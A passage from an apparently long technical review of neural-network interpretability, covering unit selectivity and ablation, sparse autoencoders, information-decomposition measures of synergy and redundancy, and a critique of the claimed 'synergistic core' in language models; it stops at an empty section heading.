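Superposition gives a reason to distrust labels such as "the bed neuron", but the evidence against reading units one by one is older. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units with the clearest preferences are the ones a network needs. They took a unit's average activity for its favourite class of image, subtracted its average for all other classes, and divided by the sum of the two. A unit that averages 10 for beds and 2 for everything else scores 0.67. They then *ablated* units, here by holding their activity at zero, and measured how much worse the network became. (In networks with filters that scan the whole picture, a "unit" was one filter's entire output.)

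A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Replacing selectivity with the mutual information between a unit's activity and the class gave similar results. Networks that had memorised random labels also depended more on individual units than networks that had learned to generalise.

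One objection is that overall accuracy can hide severe damage to a single class. If a network distinguishes 1,000 classes and recognises beds 80% of the time, losing the ability to recognise beds lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class in a network trained to recognise places. Removing a unit selective for beds greatly reduced accuracy on bed-related classes, and a unit's selectivity predicted such class-specific damage reasonably well.

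Ablation can also miss the importance of redundant units. If two units carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which removing many units together showed that selectivity was mildly beneficial after all. Ablation also tests only a network that has already learned to rely on its units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this by penalising selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. So a selective unit can do a specific job in a trained network, even though another network could manage without any.

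A unit's label, such as "face-selective", can also be a poor guide to how the unit responds. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, searched 35 trained vision networks for units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes, using the pictures that neuroscientists use to find the matching regions in people. They found such units in the trained networks but, by the same criterion, none in 20 untrained ones. They then compared the units' responses with brain responses to 515 photographs that eight people had viewed in a scanner. After correction for noise, the face region's responses correlated at about 0.98 between people. The best network's face units fell 0.32 short of that.

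The mismatches were partly interpretable. The networks' face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and their body units reacted strongly to visible limbs. Which units counted as selective also depended heavily on the set of test pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty used a layer's activity to predict the brain's responses. Removing the selective units made little difference to the predictions, but using only those units made them substantially worse, so the useful information was spread across the layer.

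This is compatible with Khosla and colleagues' finding that single units in brains and networks pick out consistent directions, because the directions in a network and a brain can match far better than chance and still match less well than those in two people's brains. Each point in a brain scan averages a great many neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how closely an artificial unit resembles a single neuron.

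### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that do not match the units, it might still be possible to find those directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features, ideally with one meaning each. For an activity pattern **x**, it computes a long list of strengths *z*ⱼ, none negative and most of them zero, and adds up the corresponding directions **d**ⱼ. In the standard version, training minimises

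$$\left\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. The penalty matters because several combinations of features can give the same activity. In the triangle, the activity (0.33, 0) could come from feature 1 at a third of full strength, or from feature 1 at full strength with the other two at two thirds. The strengths add up to 0.33 in the first case and 2.33 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature, which is the right answer only if features really are sparse.

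Dictionaries for language models are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features to describe lists of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Early autoencoders had found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology in small models, and researchers soon applied the method to much larger ones. Korznikov and colleagues asked how to tell whether such features are the ones the model uses.

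The first test used artificial activity made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, found 43%. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity, which researchers would normally take as a good sign. When all features were equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% of them and one of the others found only three. The features could therefore be recovered, at least in that easier case, but a good reconstruction did not show that an autoencoder had recovered them.

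Real models have no answer key. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at its random starting values or close to them:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
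| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions did almost as well, so these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But calling one of the versions random is a little strong, because training could move each direction as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Up to 36% of the squared length of such a direction can come from training. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this allows a lot of learning.

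Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar problem in vision models. They had a language model guess from a few captioned pictures what a feature responds to, then predict the feature's activity on other pictures. A user study supported this scoring method. The standard scores for autoencoders did not correlate with scores from this method or with one another.

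Tests in 2025 had already found that autoencoder features generalise poorly between tasks, work less well than hoped in practical applications and depend on the random numbers used to start training. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many autoencoders from different random starts. The features that reappeared in every run carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and predict its output. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Yet together they occupied much the same subspaces in every run, as if only the axes within them had changed, so the rotation problem seen with neurons also arises with features.

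### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a ring, much as the brain does with head direction. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, and ages and temperatures also form smooth shapes. The model uses this geometry. When the team gradually moved its activity from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", its next-word probabilities also changed smoothly.

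An autoencoder can represent a ring in two ways. It can use three directions 120° apart, which can rebuild every point on the ring with at most two active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position. Or it can use seven directions, one for each day of the week. If the dictionary has spare features, the sparsity penalty favours the second solution, because it needs only one active feature per day. Bhalla and colleagues call this solution *tiling* and compare it to neurons whose tuning curves together cover the range of a variable.

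Real autoencoders split some stretches of a curve more finely than necessary and covered others with several overlapping features, so a single feature rarely captured the shape. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why the features vary between runs, since many different tilings describe the same ring equally well. It would also explain why adjusting a single feature often fails to steer a model, because the change can push the activity off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the shapes by looking for groups of features that tend to occur together or exclude one another. For curved concepts, then, the autoencoder's features still form a population code, although they were meant to replace one.

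Researchers may have dismissed plain neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers tracing how a model produces an output should first test how well neurons work, because hardly anyone has measured how much autoencoders improve on them. The paper concedes that a reasonably complete account still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Its call for the comparison is justified, since the comparison takes little effort and many studies of autoencoders have left it out.

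### What full access adds

These difficulties don't come from missing data. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and anyone with a suitable computer can record them all. Stringer and colleagues' recordings of up to 50,000 neurons, among the largest ever made in a brain, covered only part of the mouse's visual cortex. Researchers can also measure what each unit in an artificial network responds to and what happens when it is removed from that same network. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) recommends combining these measurements to study which units matter.

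Most artificial networks have no trial-to-trial noise, which also simplifies experiments. Dipani and Ratan Murty averaged three viewings of each photograph to estimate a brain's response, but needed only one pass through each network. If a researcher changes one unit and runs the same input again, any difference in the output comes from that change. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, but usually because it picks its words at random from probabilities the network has calculated.

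Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, which removes Humphries's worry that a "population" is whichever cells the electrodes reached. They still have to choose what to count as a unit. They can describe the same layer by its neurons, by directions in its activation space or by the features of an autoencoder, and the choice affects every later measurement, including synergy.

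### From interpretable units to claimed mechanisms

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that research on artificial networks risks repeating a mistake from neuroscience. Physiologists found cells that responded to faces and at first offered them as the explanation of how the brain recognises faces. Neuroscientists took decades to separate that claim into smaller questions, such as what a population represents, whether later areas read it, and what each part contributes. Research on vision networks then followed much the same path. It started with striking pictures of what excites a unit, and later found that a unit's selectivity predicts its importance poorly.

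Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neuron, feature or population as a hypothesis to test, and they do not conclude that the population is always the right level. They point to experiments in which changing a single interpretable unit altered a network's output. In their history, they cite Dipani and Ratan Murty as evidence that selective units matter little for a network's task, but that study tested how well the units predict brain responses.

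Much of their argument depends on the difference between information that is present and information that is used. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes whether a state carries information, whether that information is relevant to a goal, whether its format makes it easy to read, and whether the system uses it. The eye's output, for example, contains an object's identity, but not in a form that a simple decoder can extract. In networks, researchers test whether information is present and easy to read by training a simple decoder, called a *probe*, on a layer's activity. Moving the activity along the ring of weekdays tests whether the network uses the information, so the ring is better supported than a feature that researchers know only from the examples that activate it.

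However, changing a unit does not reveal what it does. When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Similarly, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption reflects the shock to the rest of the circuit as well as the region's own contribution.

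Hu and colleagues' best example of how to proceed comes from mice preparing a movement. The activity that predicts the movement appears in both halves of the brain. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Neither half was necessary alone, because each could restore the other. An experimenter who silenced only one half might have concluded that this half didn't matter.

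## What must change before the measures fit an artificial network?

Neuroscientists developed the measures of synergy and redundancy for neurons that respond a little differently each time they receive the same stimulus. Most artificial networks have no such noise, so the probabilities in the formulas must come from the choice of inputs. A researcher collects a set of images or texts, usually treats each as equally likely, and records how the activity varies across the set.

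The result then depends on the set of images, even if the network stays the same. Suppose one unit detects wheels and another detects windscreens. If the set has equal numbers of cars and cats, either unit is enough to recognise a car, and the pair has one bit of redundancy and no synergy. If the set has equal numbers of cars, cats, bicycles and motorboats, only the cars have both wheels and a windscreen. Recognising a car then requires an AND of the two units, and the pair has 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

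The lack of noise also means that net synergy can be positive only if the target is less detailed than the complete input, such as a label that many inputs share. The same is true of noiseless neurons.

### Infinite or constant information

Suppose a network classifies images of ten equally common digits, and the activity of its neurons varies continuously. Even before training, two different images almost never produce exactly the same activity in a neuron. An ideal decoder could therefore identify any image in the set from one neuron's exact activity and look up its label. Each neuron would carry all 3.32 bits about the digit, in every layer and at every stage of training, and a PID would report nothing but redundancy. (Rectifiers are a partial exception, because they turn many different inputs into zero.)

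*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) describes the same problem for information about the input. In a network without noise or rectifiers, a layer's information about the input is infinite if the input varies continuously. If the inputs come from a finite set, the information equals their entropy, whatever the network has learned.

No later layer could use the fiftieth decimal place of a neuron's activity, so the remedies all restrict the decoder in some way. The oldest is *binning*, which divides the range of activity into intervals and ignores differences within an interval. Another is to add random noise. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.15 and 0.25 for two pictures of cats, and 0.85 and 0.95 for two pictures of dogs:

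| Method | Bits about which picture | Bits about cat or dog |
|---|---|---|
| Exact activity | 2 | 1 |
| Bins 0.1 wide | 2 | 1 |
| Bins 0.5 wide | 1 | 1 |
| One bin from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | about 1.2 | about 1 |

Binning led to a well-known dispute. Studies of small networks had reported that layers lose information about the input during training. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement on one such network with 4,096 possible inputs and found that the result depended on the width of the bins. With very narrow bins, the estimated information stayed at about 12 bits, the entropy of the inputs. The earlier studies had detected clustering. During training, inputs of the same class come to produce more similar activity, so they fall into the same bin more often. Clustering is worth knowing about,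 but researchers can measure it directly.

Adjusting the bins to the activity doesn't solve the problem. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) obtained clearly different curves from the same network with fixed and adaptive bins. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that the network changes throughout training, so bins that change with it mix unrelated factors.

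Noise is easier to justify if it is part of the network. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is present while the network learns from noise that a researcher adds only to take a measurement. In the first case, the later layers have to work with imprecise activity. Goldfeld and colleagues trained digit classifiers with noise in every hidden neuron. The networks averaged 50 errors both without noise and with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, but 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. So a little noise is harmless, but the estimate needs more data as the noise decreases, and exponentially more as the number of neurons grows. For one small network, their theory required four billion samples, though four million were enough in practice.

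Another option is to train a network whose neurons have only a few possible levels of activity. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that every network on a computer has a finite number of states, so one could always calculate its information exactly. At ordinary precision, the result would be uninformative because almost no information is lost between layers. With only a few levels, the result is still exact and can change as the network learns. However, the results describe specially trained networks, and nobody can apply the method to an existing language model without altering it.

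*Decoder-based* estimates replace the ideal decoder with a trained one. The decoder assigns a probability to each label, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the label has 3.32 bits of entropy and the loss on new images is 0.32 bits, the activity carries at least 3 bits about the label. This method works on any network, but the result depends on the decoder. In the earlier example of a light and a tone, a linear decoder finds no information about "exactly one" in neurons A and B but finds one bit once neuron C is added, although C adds nothing for an ideal decoder. Synergy can also be underestimated, because a decoder for many units is harder to train than a decoder for one and may fall further short of the ideal.

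Many studies instead treat activity as Gaussian and calculate everything from correlations. This is fast, and the results are finite unless a correlation is perfect. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) extends the approach to more than two sources. But correlations capture only linear relations. For an exclusive-or of two random bits, every correlation is zero, so the Gaussian estimate of the information is also zero, even though this is the textbook case of synergy.

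### The choice of units

Let two features, *a* and *b*, be independent and equal to +1 or −1 equally often. If unit 1 holds *a* and unit 2 holds *b*, all the information about *a* is unique to unit 1. Now rotate the axes by 45°, so that the units hold *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* (apart from a constant factor). Unit 1 is 2 when both features are +1, −2 when both are −1, and 0 otherwise. A value of 2 or −2 reveals *a*, while 0 leaves it completely open, so on average the unit provides half a bit. Unit 2 also provides half a bit, and the two together determine *a*, which is half their sum. The table gives the information in bits, with redundancy and synergy according to MMI:

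| Units hold | Target | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* | *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *a*, *b* | *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* | *a* and *b* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The rotation doesn't change the joint information, and a later layer that takes weighted sums could recover *a* equally well from either pair. But the rotation turns one bit of unique information about *a* into half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy. Both I_min and the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues give this result when *a* is the target.

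Even calling this "redundancy" is doubtful, because exactly one of the rotated units is non-zero at any time, and only that unit reveals *a*. The two units are equally informative only on average. Riedl and Rosas warn that MMI can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources, and these two units are uncorrelated. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) partly address this in *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* by splitting redundancy into a part that comes from correlations between the sources and a part that does not.

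The rotation also changes measures that need no definition of redundancy. It leaves net synergy about *a* at zero but lowers net synergy about both features from 0 to −1 bit. Gutknecht and colleagues' average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability both stay at 1 when the target is *a*, but when the target is both features, the degree of redundancy rises from 1 to 1.5 and the degree of vulnerability falls from 1 to 0.5.

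A finding of synergy therefore applies only to a particular set of units, and some sets are easier to justify than others. Neurons are a reasonable choice because each one applies a nonlinear function to its own summed input, so rotating those sums beforehand would change what the network does. The case is weaker for the individual numbers in the list that a language model keeps for each token, because other parts of the model use that list mostly through weighted sums, and the weights can be adjusted to cancel a rotation.

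An attention head has its own weights, so its boundary is real, but its output is a long list of numbers. Reducing that list to its overall size makes the calculation manageable but discards the output's content. Larger units also hide the synergy between the neurons inside them. If two neurons encode a bit as their exclusive-or, they have one bit of synergy, but if a group containing both is treated as one unit, that group appears to hold the bit alone.

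### The choice of target and time step

Swapping the target with a source can change the result just as much. The two inputs of an AND gate carry 0.31 bits of redundant information about its output. If the target is instead the first input, and the sources are the second input and the output, the redundancy is zero, because the second input carries no information about the first.

For a classifier, the usual target is the correct label. Its entropy is known, and using the same label for every layer makes the layers comparable, but it excludes everything else the network represents. The network's own output is a better target for explaining behaviour because it includes the mistakes. Both targets are hard to use when a language model is writing freely, since there is often no correct label and the output is a probability for each of many thousands of tokens.

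ΦID avoids the problem by taking the units' own future as the target, as Mediano, Rosas and colleagues explain in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2025). An image classifier has no such future because it processes each image separately. A language model produces one token after another, and *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses those tokens as time steps.

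This makes the calculation possible but changes its meaning. In a standard language model, a head's output at one token feeds only into later layers, so it can affect the same head's output at the next token only through the token the model picks, which becomes part of the next input. If two heads' present activity predicts their next activity, a likely reason is that the text is predictable. For example, a model in the middle of a list of numbers will probably write more numbers. ΦID would count some of this as "storage", although neither head has stored anything. The one-token step is also a choice, and patterns that extend over a sentence may need a longer one.

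### More than two units at a time

To include the synergy that calculations on pairs miss, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, decomposed the information in whole layers. For each term of the PID, they took the smallest number of units that provide it. Information available either from unit 3 or from units 1 and 2 together counts as 1, because unit 3 is enough. *Representational complexity* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the amount of information in each term:

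$$C=\frac{1}{I(T;X_1,\dots,X_n)}\sum_\alpha m_\alpha\,\Pi_\alpha$$

Here Π_α is the information in a term and *m*_α is the number of units it requires. If single units provide everything, *C* is 1. If nothing is available without all *n* units, *C* is *n*. Ehrlich and colleagues worked out several small codes:

| Code | *C* |
|---|---|
| Four labels, one neuron for each | 1 |
| Four labels, two binary digits, each held by two neurons | 1.21 |
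| Sixteen labels, four binary digits, one neuron for each | 1.67 |
| Exclusive-or of two neurons | 1.89 |
| Odd or even number of three active neurons | 2.83 |

The third code shows that *C* depends on the definition used. Each neuron holds one independent digit, so one could say that single neurons provide everything and *C* should be 1. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition would give that value for two such neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues used a different definition, based on the possibilities that each source rules out. Their definition also gives the exclusive-or a value slightly below the expected 2.

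They then trained 20 small networks to classify handwritten digits, with eight levels of activity per neuron and three successive layers of five neurons. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. In the final layers of a network for small colour photographs, it followed the same trend and ended close to 1. Copying the output format does not fully explain this, because when the output was a binary code with a complexity of 1.46, the hidden layers fell below that value.

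Complexity also depended on the set of inputs. Late in training, it was higher for new images than for the training images, and the difference was especially large in networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels.

The layers had five neurons because a full PID of six sources has more than 7.8 million terms. Sampling five neurons at random from a larger layer can underestimate complexity, because it misses information that requires more than five neurons. It can also overestimate complexity, because it counts information as synergistic even if a single neuron outside the sample holds it. Merging neurons into groups is safer, because the true complexity must lie between the value for the groups and that value times the group size. This range spans a factor of two for ten neurons in pairs, but a factor of 200 for a thousand neurons in five groups, which is too wide to be useful.

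Representational complexity is also hard to interpret when it is measured on sparse autoencoder features. A code with one unit per label always has a complexity of 1, and the sparsity penalty favours such codes. If an autoencoder has one feature for each day of the week, the low complexity may be a product of its dictionary and be weak evidence about the model.

Gutknecht and colleagues applied their two averages to similar digit classifiers. The average degree of redundancy about the label jumped during the first pass through the training data and was higher in later layers, while vulnerability fell. They suggest that later layers carry less information about the image, which leaves more room for copies of what remains. So both studies found that the label is easier to read from fewer neurons in later layers, although they measured different things. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that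 a linear probe on each layer could have shown something similar.

Because the averages require few terms, Gutknecht and colleagues could also study a network that compresses pictures of faces through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. For narrow layers of 12 to 20 neurons, redundancy was lower and vulnerability higher when the layer was smaller. With 128 neurons, vulnerability was zero throughout the network, so no neuron was indispensable.

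That zero was almost inevitable. The target was the input picture, and the team treated the training pictures as the only possible inputs. 127 neurons with eight levels each can form vastly more patterns than there are pictures, so they can usually identify the picture without the 128th. The same would be true of many networks that respond differently to different pictures, whether or not they had learned a robust code.

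### More information can look like more synergy

Comparing two networks, or two layers, raises one more difficulty. Redundancy and synergy both tend to grow with the total information, but at different rates. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, illustrate this with two Gaussian sources, each with a variance of 20 and a covariance of 10. The target is half their sum plus noise. Only the noise changes from row to row, and the amounts, which follow from MMI, are in bits:

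| Noise variance | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.28 | 1.00 | 4.28 | 81% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

The system looks synergistic with little noise and redundant with a lot of noise, although the sources combine in the same way throughout. A single source provides at most one bit here, because it leaves the other source unknown. The two together determine the target more precisely as the noise shrinks, and MMI assigns all of that extra precision to synergy. Without noise, synergy would be infinite. Many studies divide by the total, but the last column shows that this doesn't help.

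Noise is a serious problem for these measures in artificial networks. Researchers often choose the noise they add to make the information finite, and that choice helps determine whether the network looks synergistic or redundant.

Liardi and colleagues' remedy, *NuMIT*, compares a system with random systems that have the same total information. The method calculates the system's total information and its PID, then generates many systems with random weights and correlations, adjusting each one's noise until its total matches. The score is the real system's rank among the random ones, so a synergy score of 0.9 means that it has more synergy than 90% of them. In the example above, the score hardly changes with the noise.

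The correction can reverse a conclusion. Liardi and colleagues analysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Before the correction, total information, redundancy and synergy were all lower under each drug than with a placebo. After it, redundancy was still lower, but synergy was higher. Different definitions of redundancy also generally agreed better with NuMIT than after simple division. For LSD, the correlation between two definitions' estimates of the change in synergy rose from 0.07 to 0.69. However, a comparison with a third definition showed slightly less agreement for psilocybin.

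A NuMIT score ranks a system against random systems, so it depends on which random systems the researcher generates. Liardi and colleagues stress that the random systems should resemble the real one. For brain recordings, they also built random systems from weights fitted to the data and got consistent results. The scores become unstable when a term is close to zero. The version for brain recordings also assumes linear dynamics, which describe a language model poorly.

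A simpler approach is to rank units within one model. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* ranks heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtracts one rank from the other. This cancels any increase that affects both ranks equally. But in the example above, redundancy levels off at one bit while synergy keeps growing, so heads with more total information could still be scored as more synergistic.

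## What have the measures found inside trained networks?

The first PID studies of trained networks looked at small networks. In 2017 Tax, Mediano and Shanahan applied PID to generative networks, which learn to produce data resembling their training examples. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite that work in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* as evidence that representations move from redundancy to synergy during training. The digit classifiers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained moved the other way, towards codes that need fewer neurons, so not all networks move towards synergy as they train.

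In 2024 Proca and colleagues studied networks that combine different kinds of input or learn several tasks. According to Riedl and Rosas, synergy increases as networks learn more varied tasks, and tasks that require combining inputs depend on synergistic neurons. Part of this follows from the tasks themselves. If a network has to judge whether a picture matches a sound, neither input alone gives the answer, so a unit that responds only to the picture and a unit that responds only to the sound will together carry synergistic information about the answer.

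A network sometimes memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to handle new ones correctly. Clauw and colleagues (2024) found that the balance of synergy and redundancy shifts during this delayed generalisation, called *grokking*. Riedl and Rosas offer an explanation. If the right answer is the exclusive-or of two inputs, neither input alone gives any information about it, so a small change to the weight on one input brings no improvement on average. Training therefore has no direction to follow until several weights happen to reach a useful combination. The network first learns features that are informative by themselves, because they give training a direction immediately.

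Riedl and Rosas present this as a conjecture, with Clauw and colleagues' result as partial support. They predict that synergy should jump when generalisation does, and that penalising complex dependencies during training should delay generalisation but leave memorisation intact. Adding the penalty would be the better test, because synergy could rise alongside generalisation without contributing to it.

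Sohn, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum*, trained a network of 100 interconnected units to reproduce how quickly rats escape through a door after a warning light. In the rat experiment, the door opened five seconds after the light went off. The team focused on 24 units that behaved like cells in the rats' claustrum, a thin sheet of tissue connected to nearly all of the cortex, and measured synergy with the light and the door as sources and one unit's activity as the target. Synergy rose just after the door opened. Inhibiting the network during the delay or lengthening the delay to 180 seconds lowered synergy and slowed the escape.

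The most synergistic quarter of these units changed their code for the two events from moment to moment, while the code of the least synergistic quarter was more stable. The team used the outputs of decoders trained on the same units as sources, rather than the light and the door themselves, which makes the measurement somewhat circular. They acknowledge that another network could learn the same behaviour in a different way.

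Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for interpretable neural learning*, used PID to train networks instead of analysing them afterwards. Each of their artificial neurons has a receptive input *R*, which carries the data, and a contextual input *C*, such as a label or feedback from elsewhere in the network. Its output *Y* is either high or low, with a probability that depends on both inputs. The neuron adjusts its own weights to increase

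$$G=\Gamma_{\text{red}}I_{\text{red}}+\Gamma_{\text{syn}}I_{\text{syn}}+\Gamma_R I_{\text{unq},R}+\Gamma_C I_{\text{unq},C}+\Gamma_{\text{res}}H(Y|R,C)$$

The first four terms are the redundant, synergistic and unique information the inputs carry about the output, and the last is the randomness that remains once both inputs are known. The designer chooses the Γs. To teach labels, for example, the designer can reward redundancy, so that each neuron learns to respond to what the data and the label have in common. Simple networks of these neurons learned tasks with and without labels, and learned to recall stored patterns. The synergy in *G* is between two inputs to the same neuron, so these networks don't show whether synergy between neurons is useful.

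### The "synergistic core" of language models

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues made the much bolder claim that language models develop a synergistic core in their middle layers, much like the one Luppi and colleagues had described in the human brain.

They gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to requests for a consoling dialogue, and recorded the first 100 tokens of each reply. At every token, they reduced each attention head's output to its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. An output of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. This gave a series of 100 norms for each head in each reply. DeepSeek V2 Lite is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Here they measured the experts instead of the heads.

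The team used ΦID to calculate how much information in every pair of units was synergistic at both the present token and the next one, and how much was redundant at both. For each unit, they averaged these amounts over the prompts and all of its partners. Each unit's score was its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank. If 100 heads are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest), a head ranked 90 for synergy and 20 for redundancy would score 70.

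Averaged by layer, the scores formed an inverted U, with the highest values in the middle layers. The same shape appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite. To find out whether it came from the architecture or from learning, the team analysed versions of Pythia-1B saved at successive stages of training. The earliest versions had no clear pattern, and the inverted U emerged gradually.

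The team also built two networks of heads, one from synergy and one from redundancy, with each pair's value setting the strength of the link between them. The synergy network had higher *global efficiency*, which means that short chains of strong links connected most heads. The redundancy network had higher *modularity*, which means that its strong links were mostly inside separate groups. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence, since it arose independently in brains and language models.

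### What makes a head rank as synergistic?

The answer depends on how the team defined redundancy. The paper gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas say that the team used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The documentation for the software that the paper cites supports their account. Imperial MIND Lab's page *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID* lists MMI as the default definition and a Gaussian calculation as the default method. The team very probably used both defaults. Barrett's proof that the two definitions agree for Gaussian variables does not cover the joint future of two heads, so the definitions could give different results here.

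A Gaussian calculation would have missed the synergy between two heads whose signals combine by exclusive-or. MMI also has the two-bit-copy problem, so it can attribute synergy to independent heads.

An invented model with six heads shows how far this can go. Let every head's norm have a correlation of 0.6 with its own next value, and let no head influence any other. The norms of the two early heads have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, as do those of the two late heads. All other pairs are unrelated. The calculation used earlier for pairs of brain regions then gives these averages, in bits:

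| Heads | Synergy with the other five | Redundancy with the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Two early | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Two middle | 0.64 | 0 |
| Two late | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The two middle heads have the most synergy and the least redundancy, so they would form a "synergistic core", even though they are the two heads with no relation to anything else. The links also match the reported pattern. Synergy links of nearly equal strength connect all six heads, which makes the synergy network efficient. Redundancy links exist only within the early pair and within the late pair, which makes the redundancy network modular.

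Real heads do influence one another, and nobody has shown that the core in real models arises this way, but the published results don't rule it out. The Pythia result shows that training produces the pattern, but training could do so by changing which heads fluctuate together. For example, early heads in a trained model may respond mainly to the current token, which would tend to make their norms rise and fall together.

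In the example, the early and late heads have about sixteen times as much synergy as redundancy, yet their scores would place them in what Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the "redundant periphery". A score based on ranks can show only that a head is more synergistic than other heads in the same model, so it can't establish that synergy dominates the middle layers. When the team compared models, they also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so a small difference between layers would look as large as a big one.

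Even synergy between related heads does not necessarily mean that they combine information about the text. One head may only help correct for noise in the other, like the earlier neuron that did not respond to the stimulus. This could happen if, for example, punctuation affected the norms of both heads. By Barrett's formula, net synergy is 0.085 bits when two sources have a correlation of 0.5 and only one of them correlates with the target, also at 0.5.

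The norm is also a crude summary, because outputs of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have the same norm but would push the model in opposite directions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also measured the norm before applying the weights that convert a head's output into its contribution to the rest of the model, so a head with a large norm might contribute little. They call the norm a simplification that works for large-scale patterns.

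They also acknowledge leaving out the MLP layers, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, which hold a significant share of a model's weights. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, the team instead measured the experts, which replace ordinary MLP layers, and left out the heads. Riedl and Rosas treat the agreement between heads and experts as a sign that the core is a general property of trained models. That would be more convincing if the team had measured both in the same model. An expert has no output for tokens that bypass it, so its series is probably mostly zeros, which a Gaussian calculation describes poorly.

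### Removing or disturbing the core

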